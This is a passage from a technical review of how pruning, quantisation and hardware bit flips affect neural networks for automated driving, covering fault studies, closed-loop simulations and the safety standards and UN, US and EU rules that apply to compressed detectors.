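Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, studied a network that labels every pixel of a road scene. Pruning 99% of its 31 million parameters and quantising the rest to INT8 cut its size from 119 megabytes to 0.31 and hardly changed its accuracy on the test images. They then flipped bits one at a time, 155,000 in the full-precision networks alone, and counted the pixels that changed class in ten test images.

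In the FP32 network, the numbers most sensitive to bit flips were the scaling factors between layers. Many of them lie between 1 and 2, where flipping a single bit can produce NaN (not a number). Conversion to INT8 removes this weakness by merging the factors into the neighbouring layers. Flips in the INT8 weights had little effect outside the first layer. The INT8 network was most sensitive to flips in its biases, the constants that each layer adds to its sums. The converter stores biases in 32 bits, so a flip can change them by more than the small INT8 range would allow.

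The last layer has one bias per class, and flipping a high bit in one of them can make the network label every pixel with that class or never use the class again. On average, such a flip changed the labels of roughly a third of the pixels in both FP32 and INT8. The number of changed pixels can understate the danger, however. One class, apparently lane markings, covers only about 4% of pixels, but losing it would leave a lane-keeping system with nothing to follow.

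Each bit flip was more likely to harm a pruned network, because the unpruned network has many irrelevant weights where a flip does little damage. But a smaller network occupies less memory, so it receives fewer flips. With 100 times fewer parameters, the pruned network is less likely to be harmed overall unless each flip is more than 100 times as likely to do harm.

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues assume 20 bit flips per billion hours in each megabit of memory. The unpruned INT8 network occupies about 240 megabits, which gives about five flips per million hours. They print five per hour, which is a million times too high. At the corrected rate, a million cars that each drive an hour a day would have about five flips a day in total. The paper also cites a rate for on-chip memory that is about 240 times higher, so the estimate depends heavily on the hardware. Even at the lower rate, if one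 flip in 50 were dangerous, flips alone would reach the limit of one failure in ten million hours that Gleirscher and colleagues adopted for freight trains.

Few researchers have followed a bit flip through to the vehicle's behaviour. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, did so in a closed-loop test of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. As the simulated car drove at 35 mph towards slower or stopping traffic, they flipped two bits in the network's weights, because standard error-correcting memory repairs single flips.

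| Which bits flipped, and when | Unsafe following distance | Lane departure | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random bits, random time | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Most harmful bits found, random time | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Most harmful bits found, riskiest moment | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Random bit flips were almost harmless, which is reassuring about flips caused by cosmic rays, but the number of runs was small compared with the 53 billion possible pairs. The lower rows describe an attacker who can choose which bits to flip and when. Faults that steered the car to the right led to a hazard after 1.32 seconds on average, less than the 1.5 seconds a driver may need to look up and react.

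Zhao and colleagues tested their bit-flip attack on FP32 weights and, in a newer version of openpilot, on FP16 weights, where the chosen flips still caused lane departures in half the runs. They did not test INT8. The harmful flips were mostly in exponent and sign bits. INT8 weights have no exponent, so the same attack might need more flips, but it would not necessarily fail. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite earlier work in which 13 chosen flips among 93 million bits made an INT8 image classifier malfunction.

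Real faults can also corrupt many numbers at once. Munir (2026), in *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, simulated such faults in YOLOP, a network that detects objects, drivable road and lane lines together. Corrupting a whole row of weights did much more harm than corrupting a single point. Lane lines were the most sensitive output. The confidence scores of detected objects were less affected, so a check that monitors only those scores could miss the fault. YOLOP was not quantised in these tests. *SPINE* (2026), which covers quantised networks on small processors, reports that most earlier fault studies likewise used floating-point models and tested one fault at a time, although bit flips can accumulate in a running system.

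## Does compression change how the vehicle drives?

Detector scores can't show whether compression changes how a vehicle drives, because a tracker, a planner and a controller process the detector's output before the vehicle acts on it. They absorb some errors and amplify others. A compressed detector that misses slightly more objects may also leave the car more room to stop if its results arrive sooner. Few researchers have let compressed networks control a simulated vehicle, and their results range from no measurable change in collisions to failed stopping tests.

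### Errors that never reach the brakes

*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a detector's errors change a car's actions. The study ran one YOLOv8 detector on road images at several resolutions and passed its output to a simple controller that keeps speed, slows down or brakes hard. On nuScenes, images 320 pixels wide, which have a ninth as many pixels as images 960 pixels wide, led to the same action on 96.5% of frames. The agreement is high partly because most frames need no braking. On frames that did need braking, the low-resolution detector missed the most important object about 15% of the time.

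Shifting the image by one pixel changed the action on about 1% of frames. If an INT8 detector changes 1% of braking decisions, its effect is no larger than that of a one-pixel shift.

Later stages can also turn one kind of failure into another. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) adds a separate emergency brake to a driving model and tests it in 150 simulated scenes. Without the brake, the car caused a collision in 35 scenes. With it, the car still caused a collision in 9 of those 35, and 9 went perfectly. In 11, another vehicle hit the car from behind. In the other 6, the car left its lane or the road, or made too little progress.

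### How much distance does a faster detector save?

Karimov and colleagues also timed their YOLO12 detectors on a desktop graphics card. The largest took 61.3 milliseconds per image in FP32 and 18.4 in INT8. At 60 mph, a car travels 1.15 metres in the 42.9 milliseconds saved. If a car braking at 7 m/s² would only just have stopped in time, it would hit the obstacle at about 9 mph if it started braking 1.15 metres later.

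The saving can be larger, because the FP32 model is too slow to process every frame from a camera that records 30 frames per second. If it processes every second frame and a hazard appears just after a processed one, the next processed frame comes 67 milliseconds later and the result takes another 61. In the same situation the INT8 model needs about 52 milliseconds in total, so the car travels 2 metres less before the result is ready.

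But the 42.9 milliseconds saved is only 1.3 camera frames. If lower confidence scores make the INT8 model detect a pedestrian two frames later than the original, the car reacts later overall. Karimov and colleagues report average accuracy, not when each model first detects an approaching object, so their data don't show which effect is larger.

FP16 avoided the problem in these tests. The largest model took 18.2 milliseconds in FP16, slightly less than in INT8, and lost almost no accuracy. Karimov and colleagues write that INT8 reduced delay the most, but in their measurements FP16 was faster at all five model sizes.

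Comparing a model with its own INT8 version shows how much conversion degrades it, but the fair way to choose which model to install is to compare all the models that meet the car's time limit. The table applies three invented limits to the YOLO12 results and shows the most accurate model that meets each one, with its mAP@0.5:0.95.

| Time limit | FP32 | FP16 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 ms | Nano, 0.405 | Medium, 0.522 | Medium, 0.485 |
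| 12 ms | Small, 0.476 | Large, 0.535 | Large, 0.508 |
| 21 ms | Medium, 0.523 | Extra-large, 0.551 | Extra-large, 0.520 |

With 21 milliseconds available, the extra-large model in INT8 does no better than the medium model in FP32. With 7 milliseconds, INT8 does far better than FP32, in which only the smallest model runs in time. FP16 gives the best result in every row.

That ranking holds for one graphics card and for everyday photographs. Shin found that INT8 is faster only on chips with a suitable instruction for adding up integer products. On the Jetson Orin, for example, PointPillars ran faster in INT8 than in FP16. An engineer has to compare the formats on the chip that will go into the car.

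### Braking in simulation

*A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026) tests number formats in closed loop on a very small network, with 6,210 parameters, that outputs driving commands directly. The FP32 original and the FP16 version passed all five sets of driving tasks. The INT8 version passed three and failed the two that involve stopping. It was about 1.5 times faster than FP32, but this saved only 6.5 microseconds, in which a car at 60 mph moves less than a fifth of a millimetre. The result may not carry over to a road detector, which has over a thousand times as many parameters.

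Pham Cong and colleagues compared image resolutions, rather than number formats, in a larger closed-loop test of perception. They used 155 routes in the CARLA driving simulator on which the car has to brake for vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists. Each version drove every route three times with different traffic, for 465 runs. A route-following program steered without information about other road users, so avoiding them depended on the detector and the braking controller.

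Their own method, the "selective" row below, starts with a low-resolution image. It then inserts hypothetical objects to find where an unseen object would change the braking decision, and runs the detector at higher resolution only there and around the objects that the current decision depends on. The last row is a controller that receives the true positions of everything from the simulator.

| Input to the detector | Share of pixels processed | Missed braking episodes per run | Needless hard braking per run | Runs with a preventable collision |
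|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 pixels wide | 4% | 0.44 | 4.25 | 7 |
| 512 pixels wide | 10% | 0.35 | 3.90 | 8 |
| 960 pixels wide | 38% | 0.33 | 3.97 | 5 |
| Full image | All | 0.32 | 4.77 | 6 |
| Selective | 8% | 0.28 | 3.07 | 2 |
| True positions | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A collision counts as preventable if it was not a side or rear impact and the need to brake arose early enough. Across the five camera-based versions, there were about 800 missed braking episodes but only 28 runs with a preventable collision. Better image quality did not always mean fewer collisions, since the full image led to more than the one 960 pixels wide. One collision occurred even with perfect knowledge of the scene.

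If the difference between 7 and 5 collisions is real, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 11,000 independent runs of each version, instead of 465. Driving both versions on the same routes would reduce that number, but a test of this size could still easily miss a modest effect of compression on collisions. Missed braking episodes are frequent enough to compare with far fewer runs, although most of them end without a crash.

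The simulator applied each braking decision in the same time step as the image it came from, so a detector's speed did not affect the results. A compressed detector would therefore have gained no advantage from running faster. This isolates the effect of detection errors, but an engineer would have to add each model's real delay to find out which one drives better.

### Pruning a model that sees and plans

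Some newer driving models have no separate detector. Nvidia's Alpamayo takes in camera images and the car's recent motion and writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why. A second network, called the action expert, uses this reasoning and the images to produce a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The model doesn't output bounding boxes around objects that engineers could score, so they have to judge a compressed version by its answers and its driving.

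Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, shrank an 11-billion-parameter version of Alpamayo by structured pruning, which removes whole units instead of scattered weights. They removed attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the input, and channels in the layers between them.

To decide which units to remove, the researchers attach an imaginary gate to each unit's output, with a value of 1. Setting the gate to 0 would remove the unit. The slope of the network's error with respect to the gate gives an estimate of how much the error would change:

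importance = average over sample clips of |∂(error) / ∂(gate)|

They calculated this on 100 driving clips, removed the units with the lowest importance in each layer, and did not retrain the network.

Which units rank as important depends on the error used to rank them. One error measures how well the model predicts the words of its explanation, and the other how well it predicts the path. The two rankings largely agree in the first 22 of the main network's 36 layers and diverge after that. In the late layers, the units that matter for the explanation mostly process text, while those that matter for the path also draw on the images and the car's motion. Even when both tasks use the same words, the explanation uses them to predict the next word, while the action expert uses them as information for steering.

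Kim and colleagues therefore rank every unit twice, once for reasoning and once for the path, and use the higher of the two ranks. If pruning removes 13 of the 32 heads in a layer, a head ranked 5th from the bottom for reasoning and 30th for the path gets a rank of 30 and stays. A head ranked 8th and 11th gets a rank of 11 and is removed.

The pruned models were tested in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds recorded drives. The tests covered 150 randomly chosen scenes and 100 chosen for high speed and sharp turns, with two runs per scene. The table gives the published rates as counts over all 500 runs. Path error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of six predicted paths, measured on 500 other clips without simulation.

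| Units kept according to | Parameters removed | At-fault collisions | Runs that left the road | Path error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0% | 18 | 74 | 0.84 |
| Both errors | 24% | 15 | 58 | 0.95 |
| Both errors | 30% | 13 | 53 | 1.24 |
| Both errors, action expert also pruned | 39.4% | 13 | 65 | 0.95 |
| Path error only | 30% | 43 | 79 | 2.82 |
| Reasoning error only | 30% | 56 | 120 | 5.15 |

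The 39.4% version is the 24% version with most of the action expert's channels also removed, which explains why their path errors match. The expert kept only 516 of 8,256 channels per layer. Keeping 516 random channels instead raised the path error to 3.47 metres, so which channels are kept matters far more than how many.

The drop from 18 collisions to 15 or 13 could be due to chance. For the 24% version, the 95% interval runs from a collision rate 2.6 percentage points lower than the original's to one 1.4 points higher. The upper end would mean about 25 collisions instead of 18, so the test rules out a much larger increase but not one of about 40%. The damage from poor pruning is much clearer. With the same 30% of parameters removed, the number of collisions ranged from 13 to 59 across the six methods the researchers compared.

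The pruned models' driving scores improved while their path errors grew. AlpaSim's score is the share of the recorded route that the car covers, set to zero if the car leaves the road or causes a collision. On the random scenes, the score rose from 0.750 to 0.828 with the 24% version, but collisions and road departures together fell by only two percentage points. Most of the gain must therefore come from covering more of the route rather than from safer driving.

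Kim and colleagues point out that the simulator stops scoring a car that strays more than 4 metres from the recorded path, even if it has taken another valid route. They show scenes in which the original model lost points this way. But by their count, the 24% version lost about as much to this rule as the original, so the rule doesn't explain the improvement.

The written explanations are also poor evidence of safe driving. In one scene with a stationary queue ahead, two badly pruned versions generated explanations saying they would stop behind the last car, then hit it. The collision counts exclude rear impacts, so a model that brakes for no reason and gets hit from behind would score no worse.

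In the smallest version, pruning cut the time per plan from 1,342 to 978 milliseconds and peak memory by 37%. At 60 mph, the car travels 36 metres while the original model computes a plan and 26 metres while the pruned model does. The description of the closed-loop test doesn't mention computing time, so the faster planning probably didn't affect the scores. *FlashDrive* (2026) speeds up Alpamayo by other means, such as reusing earlier calculations. It cut each simulation step, including image rendering, from 1,150 to 463 milliseconds. The car made the same progress as before, but its largest distance from the recorded path grew from 20.0 to 22.4 metres.

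### When a hardware fault reaches the steering

Hardware faults also show how much error a vehicle's control system can absorb. In *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*, Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026) traced how bit flips in the YOLOP network affect steering. They first flipped the top bit of each of the network's 7.9 million weights in turn and recorded how far its estimate of the lane centre moved on a few still images. Then they took the 1,000 most harmful flips for each of nine scenarios and let the faulty network steer a simulated car. The scenarios covered three situations (a straight road, a winding road and another vehicle cutting in), each in daylight, at night and in rain.

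Even among these worst cases, few faults pushed the car out of its lane. The researchers count two departures in daylight, three at night and nine in rain, and conclude that the controller compensated for 99.1% to 99.8% of the faults. Those percentages match the counts divided by 1,000, but each condition had 3,000 runs, so the true share may be higher.

The controller can recover from faults because it gets a new estimate of the car's position 20 times a second. In one run, a fault turned the steering wheel 45 times as far as normal, and the controller still brought the car back. Even so, such a ride is uncomfortable. At night with a vehicle cutting in, 70% of the faults pushed the steering angle beyond 1.5 times its normal value.

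The car in these runs drove at only 12 km/h, so it moved 17 centimetres between corrections. At 60 mph (97 km/h) it would move 1.3 metres. Hegde and colleagues expect more failures at higher speeds. In a second test, at 60 km/h, the car drifted towards the edge of its lane and an emergency system had to steer it back. Two of the high-impact faults made the car leave its lane despite this system, but none of the low-impact faults did. The researchers then repeated ten faults with the network running on a real Jetson board and again saw two lane departures.

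The experiment did not test a compressed network. Rounding to INT8 usually changes a weight much less than flipping its top bit does, so a lane-keeping controller might compensate for that error as well. But quantisation changes nearly every weight at once, while the experiment changed one at a time.

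## What do standards and laws require of learned perception?

None of the main standards or laws limits how far a compressed network may differ from its original. A manufacturer that converts a detector to INT8 therefore has to use general rules about faults, testing and changes to decide how much evidence it needs before it puts the converted network in a car. Committees of engineers write the standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory.

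### Four standards and a pedestrian in fog

In a hypothetical case, a driverless taxi travelling at 50 km/h in fog hits a pedestrian. Its INT8 detector scored her at 0.35, below the threshold of 0.40, so the planner never received a bounding box for her. Engineers later run the same frames through the full-precision network, which scores her at 0.43.

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. Engineers rate each hazard for severity, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter) and controllability (whether a driver or anyone else could still prevent harm). The three ratings give a level from A to D, with D the strictest. A driverless car's failure to brake for a pedestrian gets the worst ratings for severity and controllability. It is level D if engineers count all town driving, but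 would be level B if they counted only driving in fog and that made up less than 1% of driving time. The standard forbids dividing situations so finely that the level drops without good reason.

At level D, random hardware faults must cause the hazard less than once in 100 million hours. ISO 26262 sets no such limit for software. Developers instead follow prescribed methods of design, review and testing, which get stricter as the level rises. The standard would apply to the fog crash if a camera cable had failed or a flipped bit had corrupted the network's last layer, but not if every part worked as designed, because then there was no malfunction.

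ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers that situation, in which a system works as designed but is not good enough. In the standard's terms, fog is a triggering condition. Engineers look for such conditions, estimate the remaining risk against a criterion that they choose and justify, and then improve the system or restrict its use. For example, the taxi could slow down until it can stop within the distance at which it detects people. Suppose the detector reliably finds pedestrians in fog only from 15 metres. With half a second to respond and braking of 7 m/s², the taxi could drive at no more than about 41 km/h. If conversion to INT8 shortened that range to 12 metres, the limit would fall to about 36 km/h.

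The newest of the four, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, applies to AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It covers risk from insufficient outputs (such as a weak score), systematic errors, and random hardware errors (such as a corrupted weight). The clauses on requirements cover defining the range of inputs, limiting how often the network's output falls short, and designing metrics and thresholds. For the taxi, the developer might limit the share of pedestrians missed within stopping distance at each level of visibility, then check that the training and test data contain enough foggy scenes to support the claim. ISO/PAS 8800 provides a framework for such limits, but the developer has to choose the numbers.

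UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case but sets no pass mark for driving performance. The developer states a claim, such as that the taxi detects pedestrians in time to stop in any weather in which it operates, and supports it with an argument and evidence that an independent assessor reviews. The developer also defines indicators that would show if a claim had become false. A suitable indicator for this claim is the number of pedestrians the taxi first detects when it is already too close to stop. If the evidence came from the full-precision network, it does not by itself show that the claim holds for the compressed network in the taxi, and the assessor should notice this.

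| Standard | Requirements | Data | Testing | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Safety goals with a level from A to D | No rules for training data | Stricter methods at higher levels, and limits on hardware faults | Collect reports of malfunctions |
| ISO 21448 | Criteria for acceptable remaining risk | Scenarios and triggering conditions | Known hazardous scenarios, and a search for unknown ones | Look for new hazardous scenarios |
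| ISO/PAS 8800 | Limits on insufficient outputs of the AI | A life cycle for each dataset, from requirements to maintenance | The network alone, then the integrated system, then the vehicle | Collect field data and re-evaluate the argument |
| UL 4600 | Claims in a safety case | Justification of the data as evidence | Evidence for each claim, and independent assessment | Track indicators for each claim |

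The four overlap on conversion errors. When Kaur and colleagues' converted detector rounded every confidence score to zero, the fault was systematic, and an ISO 26262 process should catch it. A network that gives slightly lower scores to people in fog has a performance limitation, which falls under ISO 21448. Both errors come from the same rounding, and a company whose conversion team followed only one of the standards could miss the other error.

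### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted two texts on automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) also suits countries that do not. The two texts have largely the same requirements and apply to systems that do all the driving while switched on, so they do not cover the Tesla driver assistance that NHTSA is investigating for crashes in poor visibility.

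Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains the main duties in the draft GTR. A manufacturer must run a safety management system, meaning procedures that govern safety from development until after sale, with periodic internal and external audits. It must also write a safety case to show that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk, and define the conditions in which the system may operate, including weather and lighting. The evidence must come from simulation, track tests and road tests. Authorities judge whether the simulation is credible, and they may require demonstrations or additional tests.

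The taxi's manufacturer would first have to declare whether its operating conditions include fog, and down to what visibility. If fog is excluded, the taxi has to recognise that it is leaving those conditions and reach a safe state. Safety in fog then depends on the system that measures visibility instead of the pedestrian detector, and that system can also fail.

Neither text sets numerical requirements for perception, such as a minimum recall or detection distance, or a maximum miss rate. The draft, as quoted by Sidley, requires the system to "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance". The overall benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The omission of numerical requirements was deliberate. According to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information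 on the amendments introduced* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

Draft guidance from spring 2026 shows how assessors might handle a case like the taxi's. They can choose confirmatory tests inside the declared operating conditions, at their edge or beyond them, and can run some of these in simulation. They could therefore test the system with a pedestrian at the lowest visibility the manufacturer claims it can handle. They can judge whether the manufacturer has tested enough by looking at coverage of environments, skills, scenario types and traffic rules, though according to the guidance none of these is sufficient alone (GlobalAutoRegs). Another proposal, on testing how a system falls back to a safe state, removed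 statistical methods for choosing the sample size and asked manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios instead. For a rare failure, such a justification is weak unless it includes the kind of calculation behind the rule of three.

After deployment, manufacturers must notify authorities of critical occurrences, report significant ones soon afterwards, and report broader trends periodically. In the draft, the triggers included medical attention for an injured person and a vehicle that had to be towed. If the taxi detects a pedestrian late but does not hit them, the authority would probably learn of it only as part of a trend, if at all.

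The European Commission has proposed indicators that could reveal such cases earlier. In a test on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from recorded human driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect (GlobalAutoRegs). If a newly converted detector recognised vehicles later, these measures could worsen before crashes increased, but they would not identify the detector as the cause.

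### When the UN rules start, and for whom

R185 can enter into force no earlier than about 30 January 2027. The official notice (United Nations, 2026) is dated 30 July 2026 and gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the parties disagree, R185 counts as adopted and enters into force on the date of adoption. Soon after the vote, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* misleadingly put entry into force about a month away.

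R185 will bind the parties to a 1958 agreement on vehicle approval, including the EU, the UK and Japan, except any that object or give notice that they will not apply it immediately. Those parties recognise one another's approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong only to a parallel 1998 agreement, under which they take part in GTR 26. The GTR does not itself bind manufacturers. Each party is expected to start a process to bring some or all of it into national law, but may decline by giving written notice of its reasons, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). China's representative told the UN working party that China was preparing a regulation based on the GTR draft, with additional and more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).

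EU manufacturers already face similar binding rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. As adopted, it includes a footnote with an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, the same order of magnitude as the rail target that Gleirscher and colleagues used. That limit applies to the whole system, and the manufacturer has to work out what it implies for the detector.

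In the UN drafting group, which is still at work, Japan has proposed a process for deciding whether end-to-end systems, in which a single network goes from camera images to driving decisions, need their own requirements. Its paper lists concerns including limited insight into the network's decisions and the difficulty of reproducing its behaviour after an accident. Compression makes that behaviour harder to reproduce, because an investigator who runs the original network may get different results from the compressed one that was deployed.

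### The United States: certify first, investigate later

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no authority approves the vehicles before sale. The law requires these standards to be objective and measurable. No current standard specifies how well an automated driving system must perceive the road, so NHTSA relies mainly on its power to investigate defects and seek recalls.

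The emergency braking standard comes closest to a numerical test of perception. It requires cars to respond at up to 90 mph to a vehicle ahead and at up to 45 mph to a pedestrian (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The tests use staged encounters, so they check the whole chain from camera to brakes, including whatever number format the car's network uses. They take place in clear weather, by day and in the dark, so they would not reproduce the fog crash. They also include too few runs to reveal much about rare failures. A car that passes five runs in a row could still fail in up to 45% of such encounters, at 95% confidence.

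In November, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 2031. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that the delay was unnecessary. The group found the delay especially confusing because the same department is speeding up the deployment of automated vehicles, which also use automatic braking.

Crash reports are the other source of information. Companies must report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance that steers and brakes together. In 2026 NHTSA sought to renew the scheme for three years with reduced reporting requirements, saying this sharpened the focus on safety-critical information. Consumer Reports (2026), in comments to the agency, asked for more context, including whether the system was outside its operating conditions and how many miles it had driven.

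Other rulemaking in 2026 mostly removed requirements that assume a human driver:

- In March, NHTSA proposed to drop the gear display for automated vehicles without driving controls (NHTSA (2026)).
- In June, the department proposed to end brake pedal requirements for highly automated cars (Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*).

Work on how the vehicles behave is at an earlier stage. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that in July the government was developing requirements for their driving. NHTSA also plans to ask for comments on how to assess their safety, and eventually aims to find objective, practicable and repeatable tests. On 31 July it opened a consultation on updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and on verification and validation. Comments close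 on 31 July 2027, so final guidance is some way off.

Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy GTR 26 into its own law, but the regulation may influence what regulators consider a credible safety case.

### Do rules about process leave performance open?

Industry and consumer groups both argue that the UN approach never establishes how well a system must perform, and they want opposite remedies.

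The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most vehicles sold in the United States, supported adoption of the GTR but objected to much of its content. It wrote that regulating a company's processes "does not establish a safety performance floor" and depends on the judgement of the people involved. It also objected that the human-driver benchmark has no baseline and no method for showing equivalence, and that the draft sets no limit on testing because it does not specify how many scenarios are sufficient. It considered the rule that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions" too absolute, since blocked sensors and stopping distances mean that no driver can meet it in every case.

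The Alliance proposes developing objective, scenario-based measures and relying on the absence of unreasonable risk until those exist. It opposes government review of safety cases before deployment, and says no jurisdiction has the technical capacity for reviews as deep as those envisaged in the GTR. It also wants companies to be able to use their own staff as independent reviewers if those staff are organisationally separate.

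Consumer Reports agrees that the benchmark needs objective criteria, but worries that a safety case nobody outside the company checks will become a paperwork exercise. It wants independent verification by the agency or outside experts. In its December 2024 survey of 2,130 US adults, 59% strongly supported and another 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" to check that automated vehicles detect other road users as well as a human driver does.

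Regulators reply that nobody yet knows which numbers to put in the standards. In a January 2025 proposal that the Alliance cites, NHTSA stated that the data, methods and metrics for performance standards "do not yet exist". The UN texts therefore combine several kinds of evidence and require monitoring after release, so that authorities can correct a judgement that proves wrong. AAMVA, the association of the state officials who license drivers and vehicles, supports the emphasis on what a system must accomplish rather than on fixed designs. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework whose real test will be experience on the road.

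Regulators are right not to set a minimum recall per frame, because it would indicate little about failures per hour, which depend on how long the misses last. A useful limit would apply to whole encounters, such as the chance of failing to detect a pedestrian before the car is too close to stop, at stated speeds and visibilities. The lack of a required comparison between the network a company tested and the one it installed is harder to defend, since this comparison needs no agreement about how safe is safe enough. An assessor may ask for it under the UN rules, but the main duties do not include it.

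### Roadside cameras under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies some uses of AI as high-risk and imposes duties on the providers of those systems. High-risk uses include AI that serves as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. A camera system that lengthens the green phase for a slow pedestrian or switches on a warning for drivers is probably high-risk, because its failure could endanger people, while one that only counts vehicles for planners probably is not. The Act exempts narrow supporting tasks that do not materially influence decisions.

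For a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks throughout its life, use relevant and representative data, keep logs, and allow for human oversight. The system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and the provider must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act sets no figure for that level, but the provider must set its own metrics and probabilistic thresholds in advance and test against them. Most suppliers of traffic systems may assess their own conformity. After sale, providers must monitor performance and report serious incidents.

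The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for listed uses such as road traffic from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into certain regulated products, such as lifts, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. A system on the market before its date is subject to the duties only if its design later changes significantly. The Act as first adopted also gave providers of systems for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply, and most roadside systems serve public authorities.

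The AI Act exempts vehicles under EU type approval, the system of approval before sale, from almost all of its high-risk requirements, but the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. The same detector could therefore come under the AI Act when mounted on a pole but under vehicle law when mounted on a car's windscreen.

ISO/PAS 8800 excludes the development of AI outside the vehicle, so it does not fill the gap for roadside systems, although it lists object detection by external equipment among the things that can directly affect a vehicle's safety. ISO suggests using the document as a reference in fields that have no guidance of their own.

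### Trains

The product laws that the AI Act handles separately also include EU rail law, so a detector on a train follows a similar regulatory route to one in a car. A detector at a level crossing is harder to classify, because the crossing belongs to the railway but also controls road traffic.

The main European railway software standard is EN 50716 (2023), *Railway Applications — Requirements for software development*. It replaced EN 50128, for signalling and protection systems, and EN 50657, for software on trains. Developers assign each function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, or basic integrity if the function is less critical. Level 3 corresponds to a tolerable failure rate between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ per hour, a range that would include a target just under Gleirscher and colleagues' limit.

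At these levels, developers trace each requirement through the design to the code and test it there. They cannot do this for a neural network, because no particular weight implements the requirement to detect a person on the track. Engineers can apply the standard as usual to the software that runs the network, but they need another way to justify what the network has learned.

EN 50128 also marked the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at levels 1 to 4. That entry concerned software that repairs its own errors during operation, not perception, so it is weak evidence that rail standards ban learned detectors.

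### Does converting a network count as a change?

ISO 26262, the AI Act and the UN rules on software updates contain no specific rules on compressing neural networks. The clause headings of ISO/PAS 8800 do not mention compression, quantisation or conversion, but several cover topics that include conversion. For example, the August 2024 draft has a clause on confidence in AI development frameworks and software tools (ISO), where a converter would naturally fit. The UN texts on automated driving do not require any particular technology, so a rule about number formats would be out of place there.

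The older standards offer useful guidance on the converter. Under ISO 26262, engineers ask whether a fault in a tool could introduce an error into the product, and how likely they are to detect it. A converter clearly could introduce an error, and the chance of detecting it depends on the tests. Rane's conversions showed that an accuracy check exposes a badly broken network but can pass one with 4% of its answers changed. If engineers have little confidence that they would notice an error, they have to qualify the tool, for instance by validating it. The rail standards place tools that produce executable code or its data in the strictest of three classes, and developers must justify each new version.

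Whether the evidence must come from the deployed network depends on the kind of test. Track and road tests use the real vehicle, so they run the network on its own chip. Simulation may not, since a company could run millions of virtual kilometres with the FP32 model on a server. An authority could object under the UN requirement for credible simulation, but that requirement does not settle whether the simulation must use the deployed network.

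ISO 26262 is more explicit. If engineers test software outside its target environment, they must analyse how the two environments differ and use that analysis to plan further tests on the target. At levels C and D, the standard also highly recommends comparing the outputs of a design model with those of the code generated from it, where applicable. This method was devised for control software, where the design model is a diagram and the code should behave almost identically to it. For a neural network, engineers would compare the FP32 and INT8 outputs. These always differ a little, and the standard gives no tolerance, so the engineers must decide how much difference to accept.

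The AI Act's accuracy and testing duties apply to the whole system, not to the trained model. The technical documentation must describe the hardware the system is meant to run on. A roadside supplier that sells the INT8 version of its model would be wrong to declare the accuracy of the FP32 version.

Before release, conversion is a step in development, and there is no approval for it to affect. After release, the rules cover it even though they do not mention quantisation. UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, defines software as digital data and instructions, and an update as a package that brings software to a new version, including a change to its configuration parameters. A network's weights and quantisation ranges are digital data. A manufacturer that re-quantises the same trained network with new calibration images and sends the file to cars on the road is therefore issuing a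 software update, even without retraining.

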